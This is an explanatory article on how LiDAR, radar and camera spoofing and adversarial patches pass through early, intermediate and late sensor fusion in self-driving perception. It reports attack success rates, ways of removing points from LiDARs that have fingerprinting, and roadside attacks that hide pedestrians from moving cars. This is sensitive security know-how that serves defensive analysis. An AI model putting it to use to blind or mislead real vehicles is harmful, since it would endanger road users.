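# How sensor spoofing spreads through early, intermediate and late sensor fusion in autonomous driving

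## The perception pipeline and the three fusion stages

An automated vehicle senses its surroundings mainly with cameras, LiDAR and radar. Its software combines their data into a single description of the scene, a step called sensor fusion. Fusion improves accuracy in ordinary driving. Security researchers have also treated it as a safeguard against tampering, reasoning that a false reading from one sensor will conflict with readings from the others.

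Tampering comes in two forms. Spoofing means sending signals or light to a sensor to make it produce false data. An adversarial object or patch is a physical object or printed pattern that the sensor measures correctly but that is designed to cause errors in the perception model. Either can lead to a phantom object (the vehicle detects an object that isn't there), an object removal (the vehicle no longer detects a real object) or a displacement (the vehicle detects a real object in the wrong place). How far the error spreads depends largely on the stage at which the software combines the sensor data.

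### What each sensor measures

Cameras record colour, shape and texture in high resolution, so they are good for identifying objects. They do worse at night and in glare, according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques. A single camera also measures only the direction to an object, so a car in the image could be at any distance along the same line of sight. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this ambiguity.

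LiDAR emits laser pulses and computes distance from the time each takes to return. It outputs a point cloud, a set of 3D coordinates, which is precise in range but sparse and uneven. Heavy rain or fog can degrade it. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed as well as range, and works well in bad weather. However, its points are even sparser, and *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) notes that they describe the contours of objects poorly.

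The sensors therefore provide only partly overlapping information. A camera image can contradict a LiDAR detection of a car, but it provides much weaker evidence against the LiDAR measurement of the car's distance.

### From sensor data to steering

Most of the research on sensor attacks assumes a modular design, in which each program hands its result to the next. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 121 papers, adopt this design and leave out end-to-end driving networks, so their findings may not carry over to vehicles that use one. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research.)

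The documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes its interfaces in enough detail to trace data from one step to the next. The steps below follow the *Perception component reference implementation design*, which describes version 2.0.0, and neighbouring pages.

| Step | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser returns, radio returns | Images, a point cloud, radar objects |
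| Detection | Sensor data for the current frame | A list of objects, each with a class, position and shape |
| Tracking | Object lists from successive frames | The same objects, each with an identity and a velocity |
| Prediction | Tracked objects and a lane map | Possible future paths for each object |
| Planning | Predicted objects, obstacle points, a grid of blind spots, traffic signals | A trajectory for the vehicle |
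| Control | The trajectory | Steering, acceleration and braking commands |

In *SoK*, a separate systematization of 48 studies of attacks on perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) point out that each module relies on the previous module's output being correct. A false object that passes detection reaches planning in the same format as a real one. Autoware's *Perception* lists the fields in that format, which include a probability that the object exists, a class, a position, a velocity and a set of predicted paths, but none holds the raw evidence behind these values.

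In addition to the object list, Autoware sends the planner the LiDAR points that do not belong to the ground, whether or not a detector has recognised an object in them. If a patch on a stopped car makes a camera-based detector miss it, the planner still receives those points and can stop. A LiDAR attack that deletes the points would remove the car from both the object list and the points sent to the planner.

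The software of a car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) might report a vehicle 20 m ahead when the lane is empty, or miss a real vehicle standing there. At constant speed, the car covers that distance in 1.3 seconds. Autoware's tracker publishes ten times a second by default, so the later steps receive about 13 object lists in that time, and the car moves 1.5 m between lists.

The phantom has an entry in each list, with a class, a position and a probability, so a later check can at least examine it. The removed car has no entry, so it gets no new track or predicted path. If the tracker was already following the car, however, it may keep the existing track through a short gap in detection.

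### Three places to join the data

The difference between the fusion stages lies in the material they join: data, learned features or object lists.

```
Early         camera data + LiDAR data -> JOIN -> detector -> objects

Intermediate  camera data -> features --+
              LiDAR data  -> features --+-> JOIN -> detection layers -> objects

Late          camera data -> detector -> object list --+
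              LiDAR data  -> detector -> object list --+-> JOIN -> objects
```

**Early fusion** combines raw or lightly processed sensor data before the detector that produces the objects. PointPainting, a method from 2020, is a borderline example. An image network assigns class scores to the pixels. The software then projects each LiDAR point into the image, using the known positions of the camera and LiDAR, and attaches the scores at that location to the point. A point-cloud detector processes the enriched points. The class scores already come from a neural network, but PointPainting still counts as early fusion here because tracing an error depends on where the data are combined, which is at the input of the 3D detector.

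**Intermediate fusion**, also called feature-level fusion, joins learned features inside the network. Each sensor's data passes through its own layers, which turn it into a feature map, a grid with many values, or channels, per cell. Two separate research systems, both named BEVFusion, lay the feature maps out as a ground plan around the vehicle, called the bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, and merge them cell by cell. Further layers predict object boxes from the merged map. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) also covers networks that join features later, when they propose candidate objects or refine their boxes.

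**Late fusion** runs a detector for each sensor and combines the resulting object lists. Baidu's Apollo driving system combines them in its tracker. Autoware's tracker accepts up to 12 lists. Settings for each list determine whether it can start new tracks and whether the tracker relies on the existence probabilities, sizes, classes and orientations in it.

Even without an attacker, the fusion stage affects how a system responds when a camera drops out. Autoware's BEVFusion program keeps using the last image from each camera, however old it is. Its PointPainting program waits until a timer expires, then joins the point cloud with whatever camera results have arrived. The multi-input tracker continues with its other lists. For this reason, the documentation recommends against using a joint camera-LiDAR network as the main detector where camera data often drop out.

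Late fusion loses some accuracy. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) explains that this method cannot use correlations between the sensors' raw data or features and depends heavily on how good each separate detector is.

Real systems mix the stages. An Autoware vehicle can run BEVFusion and pass its output to the tracker as one of several object lists. *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes HydraFusion, which selects early, middle or late fusion according to the driving scene. A system can also be structured like late fusion but use only one sensor. Autoware's default launch file gives the tracker two object lists, one from a neural detector and one from a clustering program. Both programs read the same LiDAR, so agreement between them is not evidence that the LiDAR data are genuine.

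### Rival labels

The division of fusion into data, feature and decision stages is well established. *Deep Multi-modal Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls these stages early, middle and late. The security literature often places the boundaries between them differently, so comparing results by label alone will lead to mistakes.

Khan and colleagues have only early and late fusion. Their text describes early fusion as combining data before feature extraction, but the formula they give for it is

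F_early = [φ_img(I); φ_pc(T · PC)]

where I is the image, PC the point cloud, T the calibration matrix that relates the two sensors, and the brackets stand for concatenation. The functions φ are feature extractors. The formula thus extracts features from each sensor first and joins them second, which is intermediate fusion.

*Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion, then groups the first two as "early". The boundary between those two shifts even within this paper, which cites PointPainting both as data-level fusion and as a feature-level method that aligns the sensors point by point.

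Hallyburton and colleagues distinguish cascaded semantic, feature-level and integrated semantic fusion. In cascaded fusion, the output of one sensor's perception model becomes part of the input to another's. Frustum PointNets, for instance, finds a car in the image and then searches for its 3D box only among the LiDAR points in that direction. Cascaded fusion belongs with early fusion because it combines information from the sensors before the final 3D detector, but the fit is imperfect because a car that the image detector misses never reaches the 3D stage.

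| Source | Early fusion | Intermediate fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | "Early", going by the text | "Early", going by the formula | "Late" |
| Cheng and colleagues | "Data-level", grouped under "early" | "Feature-level", grouped under "early" | "Decision-level" |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | "Cascaded semantic" | "Feature-level" | "Integrated semantic" |

Two surveys appear to disagree about how common early fusion is because they define it differently. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) counts feature-level methods as early fusion and calls it the most widely used stage. *3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2021) excludes those methods and says that early fusion is not commonly used.

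### How studies measure success

Box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), measures how well two boxes coincide. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. For a car 4.5 m long, seen from above, a reported box that is 1 m too far forward has an IoU of 3.5/5.5, or 0.64, with the true box. At 2 m, the IoU falls to 0.38. Late-fusion systems can also use IoU to decide whether two sensors have detected the same object. In Khan and colleagues' rule, the software projects the LiDAR box into the image and accepts the match if its IoU with the camera box exceeds a threshold. IoU in the image can differ widely from IoU on the ground, because boxes at different distances may cover the same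 pixels.

Mean average precision (mAP) scores a detector over a whole dataset from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Evaluators count a reported object as correct if its box overlaps a real object's box enough or, on some benchmarks, if the centres of the two are close enough. Average precision summarises precision over the range of recall for one class of object, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions of all classes.

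Removing a single car barely changes such an average. When Cheng and colleagues digitally added a patch to a target object in 2023, the object's mean confidence score across six fusion models fell from 0.728 to 0.156. The mAP for the other objects was 0.954 before and 0.955 after.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended error, and researchers define the attempts and the error separately for each study. Hallyburton and colleagues also report how many target cars are "attackable", meaning that at least one of the tested combinations of point count and distance succeeds. The two figures can differ widely. If 50 combinations are tested on each car and only one succeeds, all the cars are attackable but the success rate is 2%.

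A detector's false detection rate without an attack also matters. EPNet, a feature-level detector in the same study, looked vulnerable to crude spoofing, but nearly 40% of its detections on untouched data were false. All of these figures describe the output of perception. Zhang and colleagues warn that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm at the vehicle level, since the error still has to persist through fusion, tracking and planning.

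### The assumption under test

Those who propose fusion as a defence assume that a second sensor will expose an error in the first. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 papers they examined propose a defence involving fusion, and they object that these proposals often lack evidence that the fusion logic could handle the attack in question.

The assumption has some support. In experiments by Hallyburton and colleagues, LiDAR spoofing that ignored the camera image generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three camera-LiDAR detectors. But when they placed the false points in line with a real car, all eight detection systems they tested were vulnerable, five of which used fusion. The camera was working properly throughout, but its image showed a real car in the right direction and did not establish how far away it was.

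A system that detects a conflict between sensors must still decide how to resolve it. Suppose the LiDAR detects a car 20 m ahead and the camera detects none. A rule that requires both sensors to agree will discard a phantom car, but it will also discard a real stopped car that an attack has hidden from one of them. A rule that accepts a detection from either sensor will keep the real car but also the phantom. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that late-fusion software can raise an alarm when the outputs disagree, but that it remains uncertain which sensor to trust. With early or intermediate fusion, there may be no separate object lists to compare, and the outcome depends on weights the network learned in training.

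## What spoofing changes in LiDAR, radar and camera data

A spoofing attack can add, remove or alter the measurements that a sensor passes to the perception software. The table lists the main changes for each sensor and the errors they can cause if later processing does not correct them.

| Sensor | Change in the data | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | False points in the shape of an object | Phantom object |
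| LiDAR | An object's points scattered or missing | Object removal |
| LiDAR | An object's points moved nearer or farther | Displacement |
| Radar | False return | Phantom object |
| Radar | Real return masked | Object removal |
| Radar | Return with a false distance, angle or speed | Displacement or wrong speed |
| Camera | Saturated pixels | Object removal |
| Camera | Blurred or distorted image | Object removal, displacement or wrong class |
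| Camera | False pattern | Phantom object or wrong class |

### Added, scattered and missing LiDAR points

A LiDAR calculates distance as d = ct/2, where t is the time a pulse takes to travel out and back and c is the speed of light. According to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026), the receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from a false pulse that arrives during its detection window. The false pulse changes the measured t, so the point appears at the wrong distance. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 m.

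The point's direction stays the same, because the LiDAR takes that from where it was aiming. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, therefore model a false point as

x′ = x + δ · x/‖x‖

where x is the position the attacker intends, measured from the LiDAR, and δ is the error along the beam. On the Velodyne VLP-16, an older LiDAR used in most of the early research, they measured errors of about 10 cm for individual points within a frame. The whole pattern also shifted by about 35 cm between frames. For a phantom car 4.5 m long, a 35 cm shift along its length still leaves an IoU of 0.86 with the intended box, so the detector can easily report it in roughly the right place.

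The number of points attackers can inject has grown quickly. By the same team's count, researchers managed about 10 points in 2017. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reached 60, and Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, reached 200. A real car close in front produces about 2,000 points across 15° of the LiDAR's view, but the early attacks worked because detectors accepted much sparser patterns as cars. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points on the VLP-16, enough to reproduce the visible surface of a car. A defence that looks for unusually sparse objects would miss a phantom this dense.

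An attacker removes an object by moving its points elsewhere. One method places them so close to the LiDAR that the sensor discards them as unreliable. Another, high-frequency removal, floods the receiver with pulses so that each point lands at a random distance along its beam. In a hardware test of this method, a detector from Apollo failed to report five real cars for more than ten seconds.

Random scattering leaves traces, but researchers disagree about how useful they are. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, expect software to recognise the disordered pattern fairly easily. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud. The two claims may concern different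 tasks, since software might notice that part of the scene is disordered but be unable to identify the genuine points it would need to recover the hidden car.

### Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting

Many newer LiDARs have features that prevent interference from other LiDARs. Timing randomization varies the interval between pulses, and an attacker who cannot predict the next pulse cannot choose the distance at which a false point appears. Pulse fingerprinting adds a pattern to each measurement, such as two pulses with a varying gap, and the LiDAR rejects echoes that do not match.

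Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested the injection of false points on seven LiDARs. They could inject a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, one of the two older models. The other, the VLP-32c, fires two lasers at once, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances. Timing randomization on the Livox Horizon prevented them from controlling where false points appeared, but it didn't block the false pulses, which corrupted more than 19,000 points and erased the shape of the room from the point cloud. On the Hesai XT32, which has fingerprinting, they could inject only 113 points.

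To estimate the effect on detectors, the team applied these measurements to recorded driving data in software. Without timing randomization, injection succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against five detector designs trained on the same dataset. With randomization, the average success rates fell to between 16% and 34%. The training data made a large difference, though, and one design, PointPillars, still reported the phantom in every case when trained on the nuScenes dataset. The researchers counted any overlap between a reported box and the intended one as a success, so these figures include detections in badly wrong positions.

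At the strength measured on the XT32, fingerprinting reduced the modelled success of injection by 3% on average, compared with 63% for removal. An attacker who gets about 100 false points past the check may have enough to create a phantom, but hiding a car requires corrupting nearly all of its points, since a detector can recognise the car from those that remain.

In 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues overcame that protection with a removal attack that concentrates on the part of the scan containing the target. In stationary tests on two LiDARs with fingerprinting, it removed at least 96% of the points within an area 20° wide and 16° high. In an outdoor test on the XT32, a car 12 m away went undetected 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

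Work from 2026 suggests that injecting a chosen shape is still harder than removing real objects on newer LiDARs. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) presents an attack that injects moving shapes to mislead a vehicle's estimate of its own position, but acknowledges that timing randomization or pulse signatures may limit the attack. *Neural Reconstruction*, by contrast, concludes from earlier tests that the existing features do not prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. The secure LiDAR chip described above uses random parameters that attackers cannot predict even if they know how the defence works.

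Attackers can also interfere with a LiDAR without using laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated electromagnetic interference with a LiDAR's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts. Interference with beam steering could in principle give points a false direction, which a false laser pulse cannot do. Checking the pattern of returning pulses might not reveal this.

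### Tests on moving vehicles

Earlier hardware tests used stationary LiDARs or vehicles moving at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked the LiDAR on a human-driven car travelling at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 2 m to the side of the lane. The attack came from the roadside and began when the car was about 110 m away.

On a LiDAR with timing randomization, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Between 10 m and 20 m, the success rate at that speed fell to 85%.

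The results on a LiDAR with fingerprinting are harder to interpret because the detector often missed the pedestrian even without an attack. At 60 km/h, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 m, 87% of the time at 30–40 m and 50% of the time at 20–30 m. Without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian 47% of the time at 30–40 m and 51% of the time at 20–30 m. The attack therefore had a clear effect at 30–40 m, but ordinary misses could account for its whole success rate at 20–30 m.

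For injection, the team used the older VLP-32c and placed a false wall in the car's path. Paired points prevent a more complex shape, but they should matter less for a flat wall, which does not need precise control over each point. The LiDAR reported an average of 248 false points when the wall was 50–60 m away and 1,016 at 20–30 m, but only 410 within 10 m.

These high-speed tests measured only perception. In separate tests, Autoware drove a small vehicle. At 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable mock car whose LiDAR points the attack had removed, and at 15 km/h it stopped for a spoofed wall. The detector grouped LiDAR points into objects without using a camera, so the tests did not show how a fused system would respond.

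Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, in *Poster: Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities* (2025), use simulation to extend the measurements to fused systems. They delete simulated LiDAR points at the rates recorded on the moving car, then pass the remaining points to Autoware. The traffic scene and the vehicle's response are simulated, so only the rate of point loss comes from hardware measurements.

### False, masked and shifted radar returns

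Radar software typically reports a target where the reflected energy forms a peak above the background. An attacker can create a false peak, or hide or move a real one. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) uses "spoofing" in a narrower sense that excludes jamming. Jamming overloads the receiver so that it misses targets, while spoofing imitates an echo to produce a false target, conceal a real one or change its measured distance and speed. The survey cites real-world experiments on a Tesla Model S.

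MadRadar, a 2024 system described in Duke University's *Engineers Develop Hack to Make Automotive Radar Hallucinate*, can cause all three types of error. According to the trade publication All About Circuits, it hides a car by imitating a broad target with no clear peak, so the radar finds no target. It can also make an oncoming car that is staying in its lane appear to drift into the victim's.

False speed is a particular danger with radar. A stopped car 20 m ahead of a vehicle driving at 15 m/s has a closing speed of 15 m/s. If the radar reports a closing speed of zero, the software will calculate that the car ahead is also travelling at 15 m/s and that the gap is constant. Comparing the reported speed with the change in measured distance could expose the error, because the distance would still shrink by 1.5 m every tenth of a second. However, the survey describes an attack that falsifies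 distance and speed at the same time, so the attacker can keep them consistent.

Placing a false radar object at the right angle is also difficult. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*, by Xiao, Zhou and Yan, reports average errors of 0.45 m in distance and 2.67° in angle in a simulation. At 20 m, that angular error moves the phantom about 0.9 m sideways, so a phantom aimed at the centre of the lane would usually remain in it. At 80 m, it moves the phantom 3.7 m, about the width of a lane. Errors might be larger in tests on a real radar.

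### Saturated, distorted and falsely patterned images

Strong light can drive a camera's pixels to their maximum value, erasing the colour and texture that a detector needs. Projected or reflected light can add a pattern, sometimes one that people cannot see. *Invisible Reflections*, a 2024 study cited by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, used infrared laser reflections to target traffic sign recognition.

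An attacker can also distort an image without aiming light at the camera. Earlier experiments showed that sound can interfere with a camera's stabilisation system and cause motion blur. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated four forms of this blur on recorded images from nuScenes. They also simulated three kinds of ordinary blur, such as dust on a lens might cause, and the effect of an extra lens placed in front of the camera, which magnifies or shrinks part of the image.

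They then tested five models that combine camera and radar data, two for object detection and three for depth estimation. Moderate changes to the images severely reduced performance in both tasks. Their three changes to the radar data had smaller effects.

These results show how the models respond to bad images, but they are weaker evidence of what an attacker can do on a road. The researchers altered one sensor's data at a time in software and did not try to produce a particular error. Their scores therefore measure a general loss of accuracy, and a large loss does not establish that an attacker could make the models miss a chosen car.

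### Adversarial objects, patches and mirrors

Adversarial objects and patches mislead the perception model rather than the sensor. Timing randomization and pulse fingerprinting do not protect against them, because every LiDAR echo is genuine.

Patch studies still help explain how spoofing affects fusion. If a printed patch and projected light produce the same pixel values, a camera network computes the same features and passes the same error to the next layer. The patch experiment by Cheng and colleagues can therefore show how a change in the image affects a camera-LiDAR model, but not whether an attacker could create that change with light, which may be fainter, less detailed or less stable than a print.

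Results from one model may also not apply to another. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news aggregator, a 2025 study of physical adversarial attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition found that some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one product, but the results did not generalise. One reason was that the commercial systems store the locations of signs they have detected, so an attack must do more than make the detector miss a sign briefly.

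Mirrors fall between spoofing and adversarial objects, and *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) treats reflective objects as a separate group. A mirror emits no signal, but it redirects the LiDAR's pulse, and the LiDAR places the resulting point straight ahead along the original beam. The attack therefore produces false measurements, as spoofing does, using only a physical object. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes such phantom points from the data of a vehicle-mounted LiDAR. Pulse fingerprinting would help little, because the returning pulse came from the LiDAR and carries the right pattern.

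### Limits of angle, distance, aim and persistence

An attack has to cover the full angle that the object spans from the LiDAR. The back of a car 1.8 m wide spans about 5° at 20 m and about 20° at 5 m. Covering a wider angle can weaken the attack. In the stationary tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, removal on the XT32 fell from 96% of points across 20° to 38% across 60°. On the other LiDAR with fingerprinting, removal fell only from 100% to 90%.

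Spoofing is harder at close range. Zhang and colleagues consider phantoms less than 5 m away hard to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors. A stopped car that an attack has hidden at 20 m may also reappear as the vehicle approaches, but at 15 m/s, a vehicle 5 m from the stopped car has only a third of a second before impact.

At long range, aiming becomes the main problem. An error of 1° moves the beam about 1.7 m to the side at a distance of 100 m, enough to miss the LiDAR. The tests at 60 km/h took place on a straight, flat road, and the attackers knew the height of the LiDAR. Their equipment tracked the vehicle horizontally but not vertically, so hills and bumps would make the attack less reliable. A relay attack, which sends the LiDAR's own pulses back to it, adds delay, so it can only place a phantom farther away than the attacker's device.

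Finally, the error has to persist from frame to frame. If outcomes were independent between frames, a removal attack with a 96% success rate per frame would have a 59% chance of hiding the car in all 13 object lists during the 1.3-second approach. At 50% per frame, the chance would be about 1 in 8,000. Phantoms also need to be stable. If a supposedly stationary phantom car jumps 35 cm between lists a tenth of a second apart, it appears to move at 3.5 m/s, and the tracker may accept or reject that motion.

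## Early fusion: false points and pixels joined before detection

In point-wise fusion, the 3D detector receives LiDAR points that already carry image data. If false data from one sensor conflict with the other sensor's data, the detector receives an unusual combination of values, such as a car-shaped cluster of points with class scores for empty road. It then either reports a car or does not, perhaps with a lower confidence score than usual, but its output does not show that the sensors disagreed.

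### Attaching pixels to points

The method has four steps:

1. **Calibration.** Engineers measure the camera's position and angle relative to the LiDAR, along with its focal length and image centre.
2. **Projection.** For each LiDAR point, the software calculates which pixel lies in the same direction.
3. **Attachment.** The software copies that pixel's colour or class scores to the point.
4. **Detection.** One 3D detector processes all the points.

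*PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) adds class scores from an image network to lidar points. On KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, the network gives every pixel four scores, for car, pedestrian, cyclist and background. Painting adds these four scores to a point's three coordinates and reflectance value.

One of the detectors they adapted was PointPillars, which Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) designed for LiDAR data alone. It divides the ground into square cells 16 cm wide and groups the points above each cell into a pillar. The original detector receives nine values per point, five of which describe where the point lies relative to its pillar's centre and to the average position of the pillar's points. The painted version receives thirteen. The first layer turns each point's values into 64 features and keeps the highest value of each feature in the pillar, so one false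 point can set a feature for the whole pillar.

The projection in step 2 is

s · [u, v, 1]ᵀ = M · T · [x, y, z, 1]ᵀ

where (x, y, z) is the point's position measured from the LiDAR. The matrix T converts it to a position relative to the camera, M describes the camera's optics, and (u, v) is the resulting pixel column and row. The factor s is the point's depth, meaning its distance in front of the camera. Ignoring lens distortion, the calculation reduces to

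u = f · X/Z + c_u

v = f · Y/Z + c_v

where the point lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead, f is the focal length in pixels and (c_u, c_v) is the image centre.

### Why the image cannot settle the distance

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the centre column is 800. A point 1 m to the right and 20 m ahead falls on column 1,000 × 1/20 + 800 = 850. A point 0.5 m to the right and 10 m ahead falls on column 1,000 × 0.5/10 + 800, which is also 850. Every point with X/Z = 0.05 lands in that column. Points that also share the same Y/Z land on the same pixel, so the software gives them identical class scores.

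Point painting doesn't pass on an image's clues to distance, such as a car's apparent size or the place where its wheels meet the road, though some camera networks use them. A high car score means only that something in that direction looks like a car.

Timing errors in LiDAR spoofing move a false point along its beam, which nearly coincides with the camera's line of sight if the two sensors are close together. A point that lands at 20.35 m instead of 20 m will therefore usually receive the same image scores, which makes the attacker's task easier. Sideways errors matter more, since a shift of 0.5 m at 20 m moves the point 25 columns across the image.

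### What the detector receives

A car 1.8 m wide spans 90 columns of this image at 20 m. The table shows what point painting produces when the car, the points or the pixels are false or missing.

| Situation | Shape of the points | Class scores attached |
|---|---|---|
| Real car, no attack | Car at the correct distance | Car |
| False points on empty road pixels | Car at 20 m | Background |
| False points on a real car's pixels | Car at the wrong distance | Car |
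| Real car, hidden in a falsified image | Car at the correct distance | Background |
| Empty road, false car in the image | Flat road | Car |
| Calibration or timing error | Car at the correct distance | Car on some points, background on others |
| Real car, LiDAR points deleted | None | None |

**False points on empty road pixels.** The detector receives the shape of a car with background scores. Shape alone can be enough for a LiDAR-only detector. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, the researchers moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to 5–8 m in front of the vehicle, where nothing blocked the view of the missing parts. In another experiment, they did the same with 100 cars from more than 30 m away, whose points were far too sparse for the new position. All three LiDAR-only detectors they tested reported every car.

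A painted detector also receives the background scores, which should reduce its confidence in the phantom by an amount that depends on training. On KITTI, Vora and colleagues found that painting barely changed PointPillars' average precision for cars, from 0.8757 to 0.8765 on objects of moderate difficulty, but raised it from 0.6784 to 0.7241 for pedestrians. A car's shape evidently already provided most of the information the detector needed. Background scores might therefore be less likely to suppress a dense car-shaped phantom than a phantom pedestrian. This is only indirect evidence, because a detector can rely heavily on an input that adds little accuracy on clean data.

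When false points project onto a real car's pixels, they receive car scores, so the image data doesn't contradict them. The share of the phantom that receives car scores depends on the distances of the real car and the phantom. A real car at 40 m spans 45 columns, which cover only 0.9 m at 20 m, so a full-width phantom at 20 m would have car scores on about half its width and background scores on the rest. If the real car is at 20 m and the phantom at 30 m, the car's 90 columns cover 2.7 m at the phantom's distance, and every point on the phantom can receive car scores. Hallyburton and colleagues built their frustum attack on the fact that the same pixels can match a car at different distances.

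The real car's points may remain, leaving two painted clusters in the same direction. But where a false pulse replaces a genuine echo, that point on the car is lost, and the detector may report only the phantom, in which case the car would appear displaced.

If an attacker makes a real car look like background to the image network, the detector receives genuine lidar points in the shape of a car, but with background scores. A phantom car spoofed onto an empty road produces the same combination. A detector that gives more weight to shape will tend to report both the real car and the phantom, while one that gives more weight to the scores will tend to report neither. The detector would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether laser pulses have passed through the supposed object.

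Training may also affect how well the detector copes with missing scores. The image network that Vora and colleagues trained for the nuScenes dataset had a recall of 94% for cars but only 39% for trailers. A detector trained on its output would therefore have seen wrong scores often for trailers but seldom for cars. It might cope better when a trailer's scores are missing than when a car's are, though Vora and colleagues did not test this.

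A false car in the image gives the detector less evidence, because painting cannot create points. The car scores land on whatever surface the LiDAR measured, which in an empty lane is flat road. Vora and colleagues show two ordinary errors that suggest why the surface matters. In the first, pedestrian scores spilled onto a wall behind some real pedestrians, and the detector reported no extra people. In the second, the image network labelled pedestrians near parked bicycles as riders. A rule for reconciling two definitions of "cyclist" then gave the bicycles cyclist scores too, and the detector reported two cyclists who were not there. The bicycles and pedestrians had roughly the right shape for the false scores, but the wall did not. Two examples cannot establish a general rule, but these are consistent with how the method works.

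**A calibration or timing error.** The software can attach the wrong pixels to points even when both sensors are working correctly. If the camera has turned by 1° since calibration, every point lands about 17 columns from its proper place in the image. For a car at 20 m, about a fifth of the width receives scores from whatever is beside the car. At 60 m the car spans only 30 columns, so more than half of it is affected. Car scores also spill onto points beyond the opposite edge. The points keep their correct 3D positions, so the likely effects are a lower confidence score, a wrong class or a missed small object.

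Timing errors have a similar effect. On a straight road at 15 m/s, a 0.1-second delay shifts a point 20 m ahead and 1 m to the right by only about four pixel columns. The same delay shifts points by about 35 columns if the vehicle is turning at 20° per second.

Vora and colleagues correct for the vehicle's own movement by splitting the transformation into three:

T = T(camera ← vehicle) · T(vehicle at image time ← vehicle at LiDAR time) · T(vehicle ← LiDAR)

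With this correction, painting points with scores from the previous image instead of the latest one left mAP unchanged at 0.339. The experiment did not test what happens without the correction. The correction also does not account for the motion of other road users. A car crossing the road 20 m ahead at 10 m/s moves 50 image columns in a tenth of a second, which is more than half the width of a car seen from behind at that distance.

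### When the LiDAR points are missing

A detector that uses point painting cannot detect an object from the camera image alone. If an attack deletes the LiDAR points of a stopped car 20 m ahead, the image network may still label the car perfectly across all 90 columns, but the software has no points on the car to attach the scores to, so they never reach the detector.

High-frequency removal instead scatters the points along their beams. The points keep their directions, so they still project onto the car's pixels and receive car scores, but they reach the detector spread over a wide range of distances. A suitable network could perhaps learn to treat that pattern as a warning, but the pattern would not reveal where the car is.

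Vora and colleagues say painting has the advantage of not limiting the maximum recall. This holds for camera errors, because the detector still receives every LiDAR point even when the image network gives some points the wrong scores. Painting does not protect against missing LiDAR data.

### Letting the camera decide where to search

Some systems use the sensors in sequence. *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) starts with a camera detector that draws a box around each object in the image and classifies it. The software extends the box away from the camera into a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region with its tip cut off, and collects the LiDAR points inside. One network separates the object's points from the others in the frustum, and further networks estimate the object's centre, size and orientation.

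A car that the camera detector misses therefore goes undetected even if the LiDAR measures it well. In two KITTI scenes that Hallyburton and colleagues examined, a car at 16 m had 492 LiDAR points and one at 25 m had 238. If strong light or an adversarial patch hid such a car from the camera detector, the software would never search those points.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation: "no 3D object will be detected given no 2D detection." They observed such misses in poor light and when other objects hid much of the target, without any attacker. If D is the set of real objects that the camera detects, the system can find only objects in D, so

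recall of the whole system ≤ recall of the camera detector

If a method uses image detections to start the 3D search, a camera detector that finds 90% of cars limits the whole system to at most 90%, even if every car is obvious in the LiDAR data. Vora and colleagues make this criticism of such methods.

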